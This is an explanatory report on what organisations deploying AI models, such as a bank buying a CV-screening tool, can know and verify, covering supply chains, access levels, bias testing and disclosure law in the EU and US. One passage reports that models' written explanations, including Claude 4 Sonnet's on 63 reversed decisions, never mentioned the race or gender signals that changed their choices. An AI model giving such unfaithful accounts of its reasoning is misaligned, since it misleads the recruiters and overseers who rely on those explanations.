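# Model transparency for governance: what a deploying organisation can know and verify about an AI model

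## Who knows what about a model

Model transparency is the degree to which people outside the company that trained an AI model can find out how the model was built, how it behaves and what produced a particular output. It matters for governance because most organisations that use AI did not train the model themselves. A bank or hospital that buys and uses an AI product is responsible for the results, but other companies hold much of the information it needs to judge the risk.

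The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) reports a survey of UK financial firms that the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority, a regulator. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, according to Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026). Only 24% of firms said they understood these systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report on the survey. These figures are rough because about 100 firms completed the survey and they described themselves. The 24% may well be too high, since firms have little reason to understate their own understanding.

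This dependence is due partly to secrecy and partly to the technology itself. A buyer who had the source code of ordinary hiring software could in principle read the rule that ranks one job applicant above another. A large language model, the kind used in chatbots and many other text-processing products, contains no such written rule. Its behaviour comes from its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers adjusted during training to fit a vast body of text. People learn about such a model mostly from records of how it was made and from observing how it behaves, and the developer holds nearly all of those records.

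### The supply chain

In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) describe a network of organisations in which one is upstream of another if it supplies something that materially enables the other's work with AI. They started with 36 model developers and identified about 9,700 organisations by searching more than 13,000 public documents. Their map leaves out private deals because public documents do not record them. Five roles matter for a single purchase.

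The developer, which the EU's AI Act calls the provider of the model, trains the model and holds the parameters, the training data and the results of its own tests. The model is often general-purpose, meaning that other companies can build it into many products.

The vendor, which may also be the developer, sells the deployer a product that contains the model. It typically writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each user's text, and decides how the product turns the model's output into a score. If the model is closed, the developer keeps the weights private and sells access as a service, so a vendor that is not the developer cannot inspect the weights either.

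A hosting company, often a large cloud provider, runs the model on its machines. It can know which file it has loaded but nothing about how the developer made the model. The deployer uses the system in its own work and sees its inputs, its outputs and what happens afterwards. The affected person, such as a job applicant, sees a decision and perhaps a notice that software played a part in it. One company can fill several of these roles. Cen and colleagues point out that OpenAI is a research lab, a supplier of models and the operator of a chatbot.

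Vendors and deployers each lack information that the other has. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) found that employers often receive high-level summaries of the hiring tools for which they bear legal liability, while vendors see little of how their tools perform at each employer. *Position is Power* (2025) observes that every organisation in the supply chain can add its own instructions to the model's prompt but can see only those it added.

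*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why knowledge of a risk may not pass down the supply chain to the user. Companies keep what they know confidential. A company may not realise that it has created a risk. Some risks arise only when separate components are combined, so nobody sees them until the assembled system is in use. A contract can overcome confidentiality, but it cannot oblige a vendor to disclose a risk the vendor has not noticed.

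Sharma and Molamohammadi give the example of a program that extracts facts from CVs, which may be unbiased by itself but still contribute to discrimination once a vendor combines it with a particular ranking method and cut-off. They conclude that no single party sees enough to audit the whole system, even if all of them cooperate. This seems too strong, because a deployer can find a disparity by running test CVs through the assembled product and measuring who gets through, though it will struggle to tell which component caused it.

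### Three sources of evidence

A deployer can draw on documentation, explanation and verification. Documentation is what other people state about the model. The most common form is the model card, in which the developer describes the model's intended uses, test results and known limits. A system card is longer and also covers the released system's safeguards and safety tests. Explanation is an account of why the model produced a particular output. The model may generate this account as text, or a separate tool may calculate which parts of the input affected the output. Verification is what the deployer can confirm for itself, especially by testing the system on its own data and task.

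Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, note that some readers care about the model, some about the whole system and some about the corporation, and that one report will not satisfy them all. The deployer needs information about the whole system. Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprints of Trust*, compare a model to an engine, which goes nowhere without a chassis, wheels and steering. Test results for the model are useful to the deployer, but they don't cover the rest of the system it is buying.

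An experiment on CV screening shows that any one source of information about a model is a poor substitute for the others. Earlier researchers gave language models CVs that differed only in signals of race or gender, and found that a simple instruction not to discriminate removed almost all bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, reproduced that result. They then added details a real employer might include: a company name, a location, a description of the company's culture from its public careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12%, consistently favouring Black over White candidates and women over men.

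The models' written reasoning did not reveal that demographic signals affected their decisions. One model, Claude 4 Sonnet, reversed its decision on 63 CVs when only the demographic signal changed, and none of the accompanying explanations mentioned race or gender.

So a vendor who published the simple test's result would have been telling the truth, and a recruiter who read the explanations would have found neutral, job-related reasons. Only a test under realistic conditions revealed the bias, and it did not establish the cause. Karvonen and Marks suspected the diversity language in one company's culture statement, but they found a bias of similar size after removing it. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about products on sale at the end of 2026, but the distinction between the three kinds of evidence does not depend on those percentages.

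### Levels of access

How much a deployer can verify depends on what access it has to the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts evaluation techniques by the access each needs. The table follows this scheme, with a separate row for weights that anyone can download.

| Access | What the holder gets | Checks it permits | What it leaves out |
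|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Test sets, paired CVs, repeated runs, manual attempts to make the system fail | Causes inside the model |
| Output probabilities | Black-box access plus the probability of each possible next word | Finer measurement, attacks that use the probabilities as a guide | Most of the model's internal activity |
| Downloadable weights | A copy of the parameters | Repeat tests on a fixed version, further training, white-box checks | Training data and the reasons for design choices |
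| White-box | A view of parameters and internal activity | Stronger automated attacks, study and alteration of internal activity | Training data and the reasons for design choices |
| Training records and staff | Data, methods, internal test reports, answers from the people who built the model | Review of data, methods and the developer's own tests | Direct evidence of behaviour, unless query access comes with it |

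Black-box access is the ability to send inputs and see outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum for an informative audit, because it provides evidence about the system itself rather than a description of it. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit.

Output probabilities show how close a model came to giving a different answer. Suppose a model answers "interview" for two applicants, with a probability of 0.51 for one and 0.99 for the other. A black-box tester, who sees only the answers, would have to repeat the query many times to notice that the first decision could almost as easily have gone the other way. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that probabilities let an evaluator estimate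 the spread of a model's behaviour directly. It also reports that developers hesitate to share them because outsiders can use them to work out details of a model's size and design.

Writers often call such partial access "grey-box", but Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, use the term for the logs, prompts and stored documents that a deployer holds without any view of the model. In their example, a financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can reconstruct from its logs what the assistant received and did. The developer can check whether someone tampered with the training data. A regulator who has only the outputs must infer the cause from them, with less confidence than either. A deployer already controls some of this evidence and needs nobody's permission to keep it. Vendors sometimes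 grant more access than this. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) cites a cooperative audit of pymetrics' candidate-screening software in which the auditors had grey-box access.

White-box access is the ability to inspect a model's parameters and internal activity. If the weights can be downloaded, anyone with the skill and hardware can do this, and can also keep one version unchanged to test again a year later. For a closed model, white-box access requires the developer's consent, though Casper and colleagues describe interfaces that let outsiders run analyses without being able to copy the parameters. Karvonen and Marks used white-box access to find patterns of internal activity that tracked race and gender. They neutralised these patterns while the model ran, which brought the bias below 2.5% in every case they tested. They could do this only with open-weight models, so a customer of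 a closed model could have found the bias but not applied this fix.

Open weights do not show which texts a model was trained on, and a developer can release them while withholding the training data. In Casper and colleagues' scheme, even full white-box access does not permit an evaluation of the data. Having the weights is also not enough to understand them. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, distinguish the secrecy surrounding closed models from the algorithmic opacity that persists in open ones.

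The value of deeper access to a model depends on what an auditor is checking. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes experiments that trained small neural networks to perform audits with different levels of access to a model, numbers of queries and amounts of computing capacity. Queries and computing capacity mattered more than access for estimating a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. Access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. The fairness result comes from 1,650 small classifiers with synthetic data and five input features, which are much simpler than a language model that reads CVs. Still, it suggests that a deployer worried about unequal treatment should assemble a good set of test cases before using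 its bargaining power to seek access to the model's internals.

### A bank considers a CV-screening product

A hypothetical bank receives 12,000 job applications a year. It is thinking of buying a product that reads each CV alongside the job description and returns a score with a short written reason. The vendor built the product on another company's closed language model. The bank is the deployer, and its applicants are the affected people.

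In a real case similar to this one, Punzi and colleagues worked with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on a recruitment system that relies on an outside company's general-purpose model. The system extracts facts from CVs, converts them into a form that a computer can compare, scores the candidates and draws up a shortlist, and recruiters take the final decision. Punzi and colleagues trace how information decreases as it passes from one party to the next. The developer gives limited documentation to the company that builds the system, that company gives instructions for use to the human resources department, and the department must be able to explain a decision to an applicant. Intesa Sanpaolo builds the system itself, whereas the invented bank buys from a vendor and so is one step further from the model.

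On the first day, the bank in this example knows the jobs it fills, its past hiring decisions and the recruiters who will read the scores. It has a sales brochure in which the vendor calls the product accurate and fair. The vendor has named the developer but not the exact version of the model. A trial account gives the bank black-box access to the product but no way to query the underlying model separately. The bank does not know what the system prompt contains, which CVs the vendor used for testing, what data the developer used for training, or whether the model could change after the contract begins.

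The bank needs three terms to judge how much this ignorance matters. Inherent risk is the risk of a use before anyone applies controls. It is considerable here because the product affects people's livelihoods and handles many applicants. If it wrongly rejected one applicant in a hundred (an invented rate), that would be 120 people a year. Residual risk is the risk that remains once controls are in place, including any compensating controls. A compensating control is a safeguard that the deployer adds because it cannot establish some fact about the model, such as having a recruiter read every CV that the product scores low.

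A transparency gap is a fact that the risk assessment needs but that the deployer cannot obtain or cannot confirm. If the vendor states that it tested the product for bias and the bank cannot check this, the bank still has a transparency gap.

A gap in the bank's knowledge changes the risk rating when the missing fact would have justified a lower one. For example, if the bank cannot confirm the vendor's bias test, it cannot count that test as a control, so the residual risk stays closer to the inherent risk. How much closer depends on how the bank scores unknowns. If the missing fact has no bearing on any harm in this use, as is probably the case for the model's exact number of parameters, the rating does not change.

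## Listing the facts a risk assessment needs

A deployer can list the facts it needs by starting with the harms a product might cause. For each harm, it asks which properties of the system would make that harm more or less likely, who has information about those properties, and what evidence would establish them. It can write most of this list before reading anything from the vendor.

### Working back from a harm

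Safety engineers do something similar with fault trees. An analyst writes a failure at the top of the page, lists the events that could cause it, and looks for the causes of each event. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) discusses fault trees as one of several techniques already listed in risk assessment standards.

The hypothetical bank might harm a qualified applicant by rejecting them because of their ethnicity. This happens only if something in the CV reveals the applicant's ethnicity, the model gives a lower score as a result, the score falls below the bank's cut-off, and no recruiter corrects the mistake. So the bank needs to know what the vendor removes from CVs, how much scores change when only the signs of ethnicity change, and how often recruiters overturn a low score. The vendor knows what it removes. Perhaps nobody will know how much the scores change until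 someone tests the product with the bank's own job adverts. Only the bank can find out how often its recruiters overturn low scores.

The bank should also decide what evidence would be good enough before the vendor answers. A reply that the vendor deletes names from every CV should not be enough, given the results in *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026). The study made 4,000 variants of 100 neutral CVs to suggest different ethnicities and genders in Singapore, and tested 18 language models on them. The languages an applicant listed were enough for models to infer ethnicity, and hobbies helped them infer gender. The bank would want to see scores for CVs that differ in details like these.

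### Why the vendor's document is a poor starting point

People are bad at noticing what a list leaves out, so an organisation that only checks the claims in a vendor's document may save time but overlook facts it needs. In *Fault Trees*, first published in 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2012) showed people fault trees for a car that fails to start. The trees had between four and eight branches, such as a weak battery or a faulty fuel system, and always included one for all other problems. People were quite insensitive to missing branches, and experienced garage mechanics made the same error as students. People also thought a cause more important when the tree split it into two branches.

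A vendor's document could mislead a reader in both ways if, for example, it had four sections on accuracy and none on how long the vendor keeps CVs. The car experiment is only indirect evidence, but its result for mechanics suggests that giving the document to an expert won't solve the problem. *Biases in Evaluation of Evidence*, a chapter on intelligence analysis, also notes that people rarely take the absence of evidence into account.

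The same caution applies to a list that an AI system drafts. *The Competence Shadow* (2026) points out that a table of possible failures produced by thorough human analysis can look identical to an AI draft that people accepted without exploring further. It argues on theoretical grounds that if people only edit such a draft, the analysis is about as good as the AI that wrote it. A deployer can still use an AI draft or a vendor's document to catch omissions, provided it writes its own list first.

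### The main groups of facts

Most other evidence is of little use until the deployer knows the model's identity and version. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models pairs of applicant profiles that were identical except for the name, and asked whether to invite each applicant to a phone screening. GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) chose applicants with typically White names 2.12 percentage points more often than applicants with typically Black names. GPT-4o-mini (2024) had a gap of 0.61 points in the opposite direction, and GPT-5.4-mini (2026) had no significant gap. Within Meta's Llama family, one model favoured Black names by 3.01 points, while a larger one released four months later had no significant gap.

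Only one of the 14 models dates from 2023, so these results are weak evidence of a trend between generations. They are much better evidence that models differ, even within the same company. If the vendor says only that it uses "a Llama model", the bank cannot tell which result applies.

A risk assessment needs the system's intended and excluded uses, because the vendor has probably done little testing for a use it excludes. Punzi and colleagues give the example of an employer that screens executives with a system designed to screen engineers. The assessment also needs the developer's terms as well as the vendor's, since a developer may restrict the use of its model in hiring.

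A model trained on few CVs in a given language may read them badly, and one trained on the vendor's test CVs may do better on the test than in real use. Sidhpurwala and colleagues argue that adopters cannot independently verify a developer's claims without information about where the training data came from and how the developer cleaned it. A deployer does need that information to check claims about the data, but can check many claims about behaviour without it. If the bank worries about CVs in Polish, it will learn more from having the model score some Polish CVs than from a list of training sources.

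Performance needs to be measured on the deployer's task and for the groups of people it affects. If 3,000 of the bank's applicants each year belonged to a group that passed the screening three percentage points less often than others (both figures are invented), 90 fewer of them would pass than if the rates were equal. An overall accuracy figure could easily hide this difference.

*HALF* (2025), a set of fairness tests, is one example of acceptable evidence. It uses 500 pairs of jobs and candidates from a real recruitment platform for technology workers. Each CV has a neutral version and six others that open with a phrase stating the candidate's gender and ethnicity, so any difference in the decision must come from that phrase or from chance. These phrases are a cruder signal than the languages and hobbies that Tan and colleagues studied, and a product could pass one test and fail the other.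 *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) contrasts the many studies in which models favoured women with one in which ChatGPT reproduced the gendered language of job adverts. It suggests that the direction of the bias may depend on the task and the advert's wording, which is a good reason for the bank to test with its own adverts.

The deployer needs to know how often its safeguards fail. In hiring, the obvious safeguard is a recruiter who checks the scores, but recruiters may still follow biased recommendations. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which 528 people screened CVs with the help of simulated AI systems that preferred some races to others. Even when the bias was moderate, participants followed the recommendations up to 90% of the time. Recruiters who answer for their decisions may do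 better than participants in an experiment, but the bank would have to measure how often its own recruiters follow biased recommendations before counting them as a control.

The facts about data handling are where the CVs go, how long each company keeps them, and whether anyone uses them to train a model. These facts don't affect the quality of the scores, so a deployer that thinks only about accuracy and bias will probably forget them.

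Changes after release matter because a test covers only the system as it was on the day of the test. If the developer replaces the model during a recruitment round, the bank could judge applicants for the same job by different standards. The bank needs to know who can change the product, how much notice they give, and whether it can keep the old version while it tests the new one.

The system around the model includes its prompts, filters, retrieved documents and the tools it is allowed to use. The company details that Karvonen and Marks added to their prompts brought back a bias that a simple instruction had seemed to remove. Sidhpurwala and colleagues found that most system cards concentrate on the model and omit components such as access controls, logs and temporary stores of past prompts. They argue that the risk from an assistant that searches a company's files often depends more on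 who has permission to search those files than on the model. Tool permissions determine how much harm a mistake can do, so a product that can email rejections to applicants is riskier than one that shows a score to a recruiter.

### A checklist drawn from the AI Act

A deployer can compare its own list with one that someone else derived by a different method. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) warns against relying on hazard analysis alone, because it is hard to think of every relevant scenario.

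Punzi and colleagues built such a list, the HR-RAI toolkit, from the text of the EU's AI Act. Articles 9 to 15 set requirements for high-risk systems, which include recruitment tools. They cover risk management, data, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency to deployers, human oversight, and accuracy and security. The researchers split these articles and an annex on technical documentation into separate requirements. They worked with the compliance and development teams at Intesa Sanpaolo to turn each requirement into questions about a recruitment system that uses another company's model. The toolkit has 94 requirements and 488 questions.

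Many of the questions would suit the hypothetical bank. Punzi and colleagues ask whether the company building the system has analysed the risks of using another company's model, including updates outside its control and biased outputs. They also ask whether the test data reflect the region where employers will use the system, including its languages and qualifications, and how the company prevents inconsistent results after changes to a model it can access only through an outside service. For a sample of the questions, they explain why the answer matters and what evidence would support it. When they ask which features of a candidate predict job performance, for instance, the evidence could include tests that remove parts of a CV and measure how the score changes.

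The toolkit is for the company that builds the system, so the bank would have to put the questions to its vendor. Nobody has yet tested it in user studies, and no job applicants helped to write it. The toolkit is meant for showing compliance, which requires a company to satisfy every requirement. It is therefore better for finding omissions than for working out which few answers matter most to a deployer's risk assessment.

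### A municipality's recruitment tool

Even a careful vendor may analyse the wrong thing. *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) describes the assessment of a recruitment tool that a municipality was considering. The tool interviews candidates by chat, scores each answer separately and gives recruiters a ranked list. The assessors diagrammed the whole process, showing what information was available at each point and what each step did with it. They used the diagram to look for possible problems before turning to the vendor's risk analysis.

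The vendor's case for the model itself was fairly strong. The scoring model received only one translated answer at a time, which gave it few clues about a candidate's background, and the vendor's tests had detected no bias by gender or ethnicity in its most used set of scoring models. But the tool sometimes passed the scoring to outside human assessors, who read the whole interview and could pick up many more clues. Recruiters could not see whether a score came from a person or a model. They also could not edit the scores, which made it much easier to accept the ranking than to challenge it.

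The vendor's risk analysis matched many of the assessors' findings, but it focused more on the models' accuracy and fairness than on how their scores fed into decisions. Its tests and risk measures did not fully cover the human scoring or the danger that recruiters would defer to the ranking. The vendor described the tool as supporting recruiters rather than making decisions, which in practice left much of the remaining risk with the municipality.

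This is a single case, and confidentiality prevents readers from checking the documents behind it. Brännström also co-owns the firm that carried out the assessment, so the paper's praise for the diagramming method deserves some scepticism. The gaps it reports are quite specific, though, and a bank could ask any vendor whether a human ever produces the score and whether a recruiter can change it.

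### How long the list should be

The right length for the list depends on how many people the system affects, how badly a mistake would hurt them, and whether anyone would notice in time to correct it. The bank needs a much longer list for a model that screens applicants than it would for one that only drafts job adverts for recruiters to rewrite. For the adverts, it might need little more than the terms of use and the rules on data handling.

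The facts needed also depend on how the product is used. Brännström and colleagues compared three ways for the municipality to use its tool. In the most limited version, candidates who met the formal requirements went through automatically, and a strong score could only help borderline candidates get through. In the second, recruiters saw the tool's score beside their own assessment, with no rule for combining the two. In the third, the tool replaced the video interview and produced the shortlist, leaving recruiters little independent information to challenge it. Assessors need more evidence about errors and bias as the score replaces other information. They can learn very little about the risk from the label "pre-screening tool", because a low score can still end an application if nobody reads the CV afterwards.

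A deployer can shorten the list by asking what it would do with each plausible answer. If every answer leads to the same decision, the deployer can leave the fact out. Some facts affect the decision indirectly. For example, the bank needs the name of the model version to tell whether a test result applies to the product it is buying.

### The bank's list

Suppose that the bank intends to use the scores to decide which CVs its recruiters read in full. Its list might look like this.

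| Fact | Harm it bears on | Who holds it | Acceptable evidence | Could the answer change the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model and version | The bank relies on tests of a different model | Vendor and developer | Version identifier in the contract and in the product's logs | Yes. Without it, earlier test results count for little |
| Whether the terms allow applicant screening | The bank uses the product where nobody has tested it | Vendor and developer | Written terms from both companies | Yes. A prohibition ends the purchase |
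| Languages and types of CV in the training data | The model misreads some applicants' CVs | Developer | Developer's description of the data | Probably not. The bank can test such CVs directly |
| Share of qualified applicants who score below the cut-off | Qualified people lose the chance of a job | Nobody yet | Test on past CVs that recruiters have rated without seeing the scores | Yes. A high share rules out this use |
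| Score differences between CVs that differ only in signs of ethnicity or gender | Discrimination | Vendor in part; the bank can find out | Paired CVs run through the whole product with the bank's adverts | Yes. A clear gap stops the purchase until the vendor fixes it |
| How often recruiters correct a wrong score | Human review fails to catch mistakes | Bank | Trial in which the bank plants wrong scores | Yes. It determines whether review counts as a control |
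| Where CVs go, who keeps them and for how long | Exposure or misuse of personal data | Vendor, developer and hosting company | Contract terms and a list of every company that receives CVs | Yes. The bank may refuse or demand deletion |
| Who can change the model or prompt, and with what notice | Applicants for one job face different standards | Vendor and developer | Contractual notice period and a repeat test after each change | Yes. The bank may buy only if it can delay changes |
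| System prompt, filters and any human scoring | Hidden steps introduce errors or bias | Vendor | Confidential inspection of the prompt and a diagram of the process | Possibly. Undisclosed human scoring would require more tests |

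## What developers and vendors must disclose to deployers

The vendor or the developer holds most of the facts on the bank's list. As of December 2026, the law rarely requires either company to share them with a deployer, so most of what a deployer knows about a model is what someone agreed to share. The EU has passed disclosure duties, but the ones that would help a buyer of recruitment software start in December 2027. The US government is about to withdraw its main rule requiring disclosure to hospitals, and its guidance to banks on models they buy is unenforceable and excludes generative AI.

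### From the developer to the vendor

Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must give certain documents to any company that builds the model into a product. If the product is high-risk, that company must then give instructions to the deployer. The developer must also publish a summary of the content it used for training, but it does not have to give the deployer anything directly unless it also sells the product.

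Article 53 requires the developer to tell the vendor enough to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet the vendor's own obligations under the Act. Annex XII lists the minimum, which includes the tasks the developer intends the model to perform, the kinds of system it can be built into, the acceptable use policy, the release date, the licence, the architecture and the number of parameters. The developer must also describe how to integrate the model, what inputs it accepts, and the type, origin and preparation of the training data.

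Test results are not on that list. A vendor could reasonably argue that it needs some to understand a model's limitations, but the annex sets no minimum.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, offers developers a standard way to comply. Its Model Documentation Form marks each item as meant for vendors, national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Developers who sign this part of the Code also promise to answer a vendor's request for further necessary information, normally within 14 days. Signing is voluntary, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. A developer that does not sign must show that it complies in some other way.

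Some vendors may never have a right to these documents, because Article 53 exempts developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and architecture, unless the model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Other vendors have no right to them yet, because developers whose models were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

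The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). A vendor that does not receive the documents it is owed can complain to the AI Office. Deployers benefit only indirectly, because the Commission has no duty to share what it learns about a model with them.

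### From the vendor to the deployer

Article 13 governs the second step by requiring the vendor of a high-risk system, such as a recruitment tool, to supply instructions for use. These must state the system's intended purpose, how accurate it is and how the vendor measured this, and the known circumstances in which it could endanger fundamental rights. They must also describe the measures for human oversight, the maintenance the system needs, any changes the vendor had planned when it first assessed the system, and how to collect its logs.

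The vendor must report performance for particular groups of people, and information about the data it used, only "when appropriate", and the vendor makes the first judgement about what is appropriate. Reporting performance by group seems clearly appropriate for a product that ranks job applicants, but a vendor with unfavourable results has a motive to decide that it isn't.

Article 13 does not expressly require the vendor to name the model inside the product in the instructions. The vendor must record its use of other companies' pretrained models in its technical documentation, but it keeps that documentation for the authorities. It also need not reveal its system prompt to the deployer. The bank could therefore receive legally compliant instructions and still be unable to match the product with any published test of the underlying model.

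In return, Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. The deployer must also ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative. If it has reason to think the system endangers people's rights, it must stop using the system and tell the vendor and the authorities. The bank would also have to tell applicants that it uses the system, and a rejected applicant may have a right to an explanation.

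How well these duties work depends on the vendor's instructions. If the vendor knows that the product misreads CVs with career breaks but does not say so, the bank can follow every instruction and still reject good applicants because the product misread their CVs.

A deployer can also become a provider under the Act, which puts it in the vendor's position. This would happen if the bank used a general-purpose chatbot to screen CVs. The bank would gain the right to the developer's documents under Article 53, but would also have to show that the resulting system meets all the requirements for high-risk AI.

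### What gets lost on the way

The following table shows who can obtain what once all the Act's duties apply.

| Information | Authorities | Vendor | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model the product contains | Yes | Yes | No express requirement |
| Origin and preparation of the model's training data | Yes, in more detail | Yes | When appropriate |
| Training methods and reasons for design choices | Yes | No express requirement | No express requirement |
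| Developer's test results | Yes | Enough to understand the model's capabilities and limitations | No express requirement |
| Accuracy of the finished product | Yes | Measures it | Yes |
| Accuracy for particular groups | Yes | Measures it | When appropriate |

Punzi and colleagues analysed the first of these losses by comparing Annex XII, the list for vendors, with Annex XI, the longer list that developers must keep for the authorities. They call Annex XII a strict subset of Annex XI, which is nearly right, but Annex XII also covers compatible hardware and software, which Annex XI does not mention. Vendors do not receive the detailed account of how the developer trained the model and why it made its main design choices. Developers can also withhold trade secrets from them.

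Vendors can rarely fill these gaps themselves, because developers hold the training data, computing capacity, expertise and most of the bargaining power. Yet the vendor is legally responsible for showing that the finished product complies. Punzi and colleagues conclude that the Code of Practice largely fails to help, because the Model Documentation Form gives vendors little more than the annex does.

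One question in the researchers' toolkit is whether the company building the system can see the whole calculation behind a candidate's score, including any part that another company's model performs. A vendor using a closed model would have to answer no. The researchers suggest the developer's model card as part of the evidence for this question. The vendor would therefore support its compliance file with a statement it cannot check, and the bank would receive instructions based partly on that file.

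Article 25(4) of the Act offers a remedy by requiring the vendor and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the vendor needs to comply. The AI Office may recommend standard terms for these agreements, but it had not published any when Punzi and colleagues wrote in November 2026. Companies can borrow clauses drafted by other bodies, though these don't bind a developer that refuses to negotiate. A group of public buyers wrote one set with the Commission's support, and the Society for Computers and Law, a British association, wrote another.

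Punzi and colleagues also argue that developers should state clearly whether their model is suitable for high-risk uses, and on what conditions. That statement would probably be more useful to the bank than a description of the model's architecture, because the bank would not buy the model if the developer prohibited using it to screen applicants.

Their analysis compares legal texts, so it does not measure what developers share in practice, which may be more than the minimum. It also seems to overstate the gap in evidence about behaviour. For example, the toolkit treats results from benchmarks, and from tests that detect a decline after a model changes, as extra evidence available for open models, but a vendor can run both kinds of test on a closed model with only black-box access.

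### What the EU's new dates mean for a buyer

The duties in Articles 13 and 26 were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment in July postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to recruitment tools, and the later one applies to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts.

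As a result, the developer's duty to disclose to the vendor is in force, but the vendor's duty to disclose to the bank is not. The vendor may already hold documents from the developer that the bank has no right to see.

Under the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, the high-risk duties apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after those duties take effect. If a bank buys an existing product now, the law may never require the vendor to supply the full instructions described in Article 13. A bank that wants them should ask before it signs.

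EU data protection law already gives the bank a firmer right to information about how a vendor handles CVs. A vendor that processes them on the bank's behalf must supply the information needed to show that it does so lawfully, and must allow audits. It must also get the bank's authorisation before it passes the CVs to another company, such as the developer. The bank can therefore insist on knowing where the CVs go and who keeps them, but it can't use these provisions to find out how often the product rejects qualified people.

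### The label on US hospital software

US hospitals have had a version of the vendor disclosures that European deployers are waiting for for nearly two years. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs a certification programme for electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary for software companies, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. ONC estimates in its *HTI-1 Final Rule* that certified software supports care at more than 96% of hospitals, so a condition of certification affects nearly all of them.

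The HTI-1 rule used this power to require information about AI. According to Nonalgorithmic's commentary *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), from January 2025 certified software that offered a predictive tool, such as one that warns of possible sepsis, had to show its users 31 "source attributes". These covered who had built and paid for the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks, its training data, its performance, how it had been validated, and how the company would maintain and monitor it. Software companies also had to manage the risks of these tools.

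Those attributes include most of the main groups of facts on a deployer's list. But the rule applied only when a company supplied the tool as part of certified software, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains. A hospital that bought a separate AI product from someone else had no such right.

In December 2025 ONC proposed another rule, HTI-5, to remove the requirement, which it called the "model card" requirement. It cited the White House's policy of deregulating AI and, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness. The proposal would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revised seven.

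ONC retreated on much of this when it finalised the rule on 26 October 2026. The final version removes only 14 criteria, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. But it still abolishes the 31 attributes and the associated risk management duties from 28 December. Hospitals can use the requirement until then, and those that value the information should save copies now.

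According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC justified the removal by saying that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. ONC also said that the safety of algorithms belonged under the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, and under a federal rule against discrimination in health care.

ONC's general case for the rule, made in the final text, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), is that lighter requirements will give software companies more time for their customers' needs and bring more of them into the market, giving hospitals more choice. The health department expects savings of $1.55 billion, but that figure covers the whole rule, so it is little guide to what the model cards cost.

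Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of commenters opposed the change. Some replied that the main readers were always the hospital's procurement, governance and safety teams, rather than clinicians. They said these teams need to know how a sepsis alert was validated because they decide whether to switch it on, while a doctor on a night shift has no time to study this. NRHA, a rural health care association, had supported HTI-1 partly for its transparency about algorithms, and pointed out that rural hospitals had already invested heavily to comply with it.

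ONC originally promoted the requirement as a way for "clinical users" to assess the algorithms behind their decisions, so low use by clinicians is a fair criticism. But it is a poor reason to remove the information from procurement teams, who might read a model card only once, before a purchase. A count of how often people open the cards would understate the importance of these readers. However, the commenters' argument would be stronger with figures on how many hospital committees used the cards or rejected a tool because of one.

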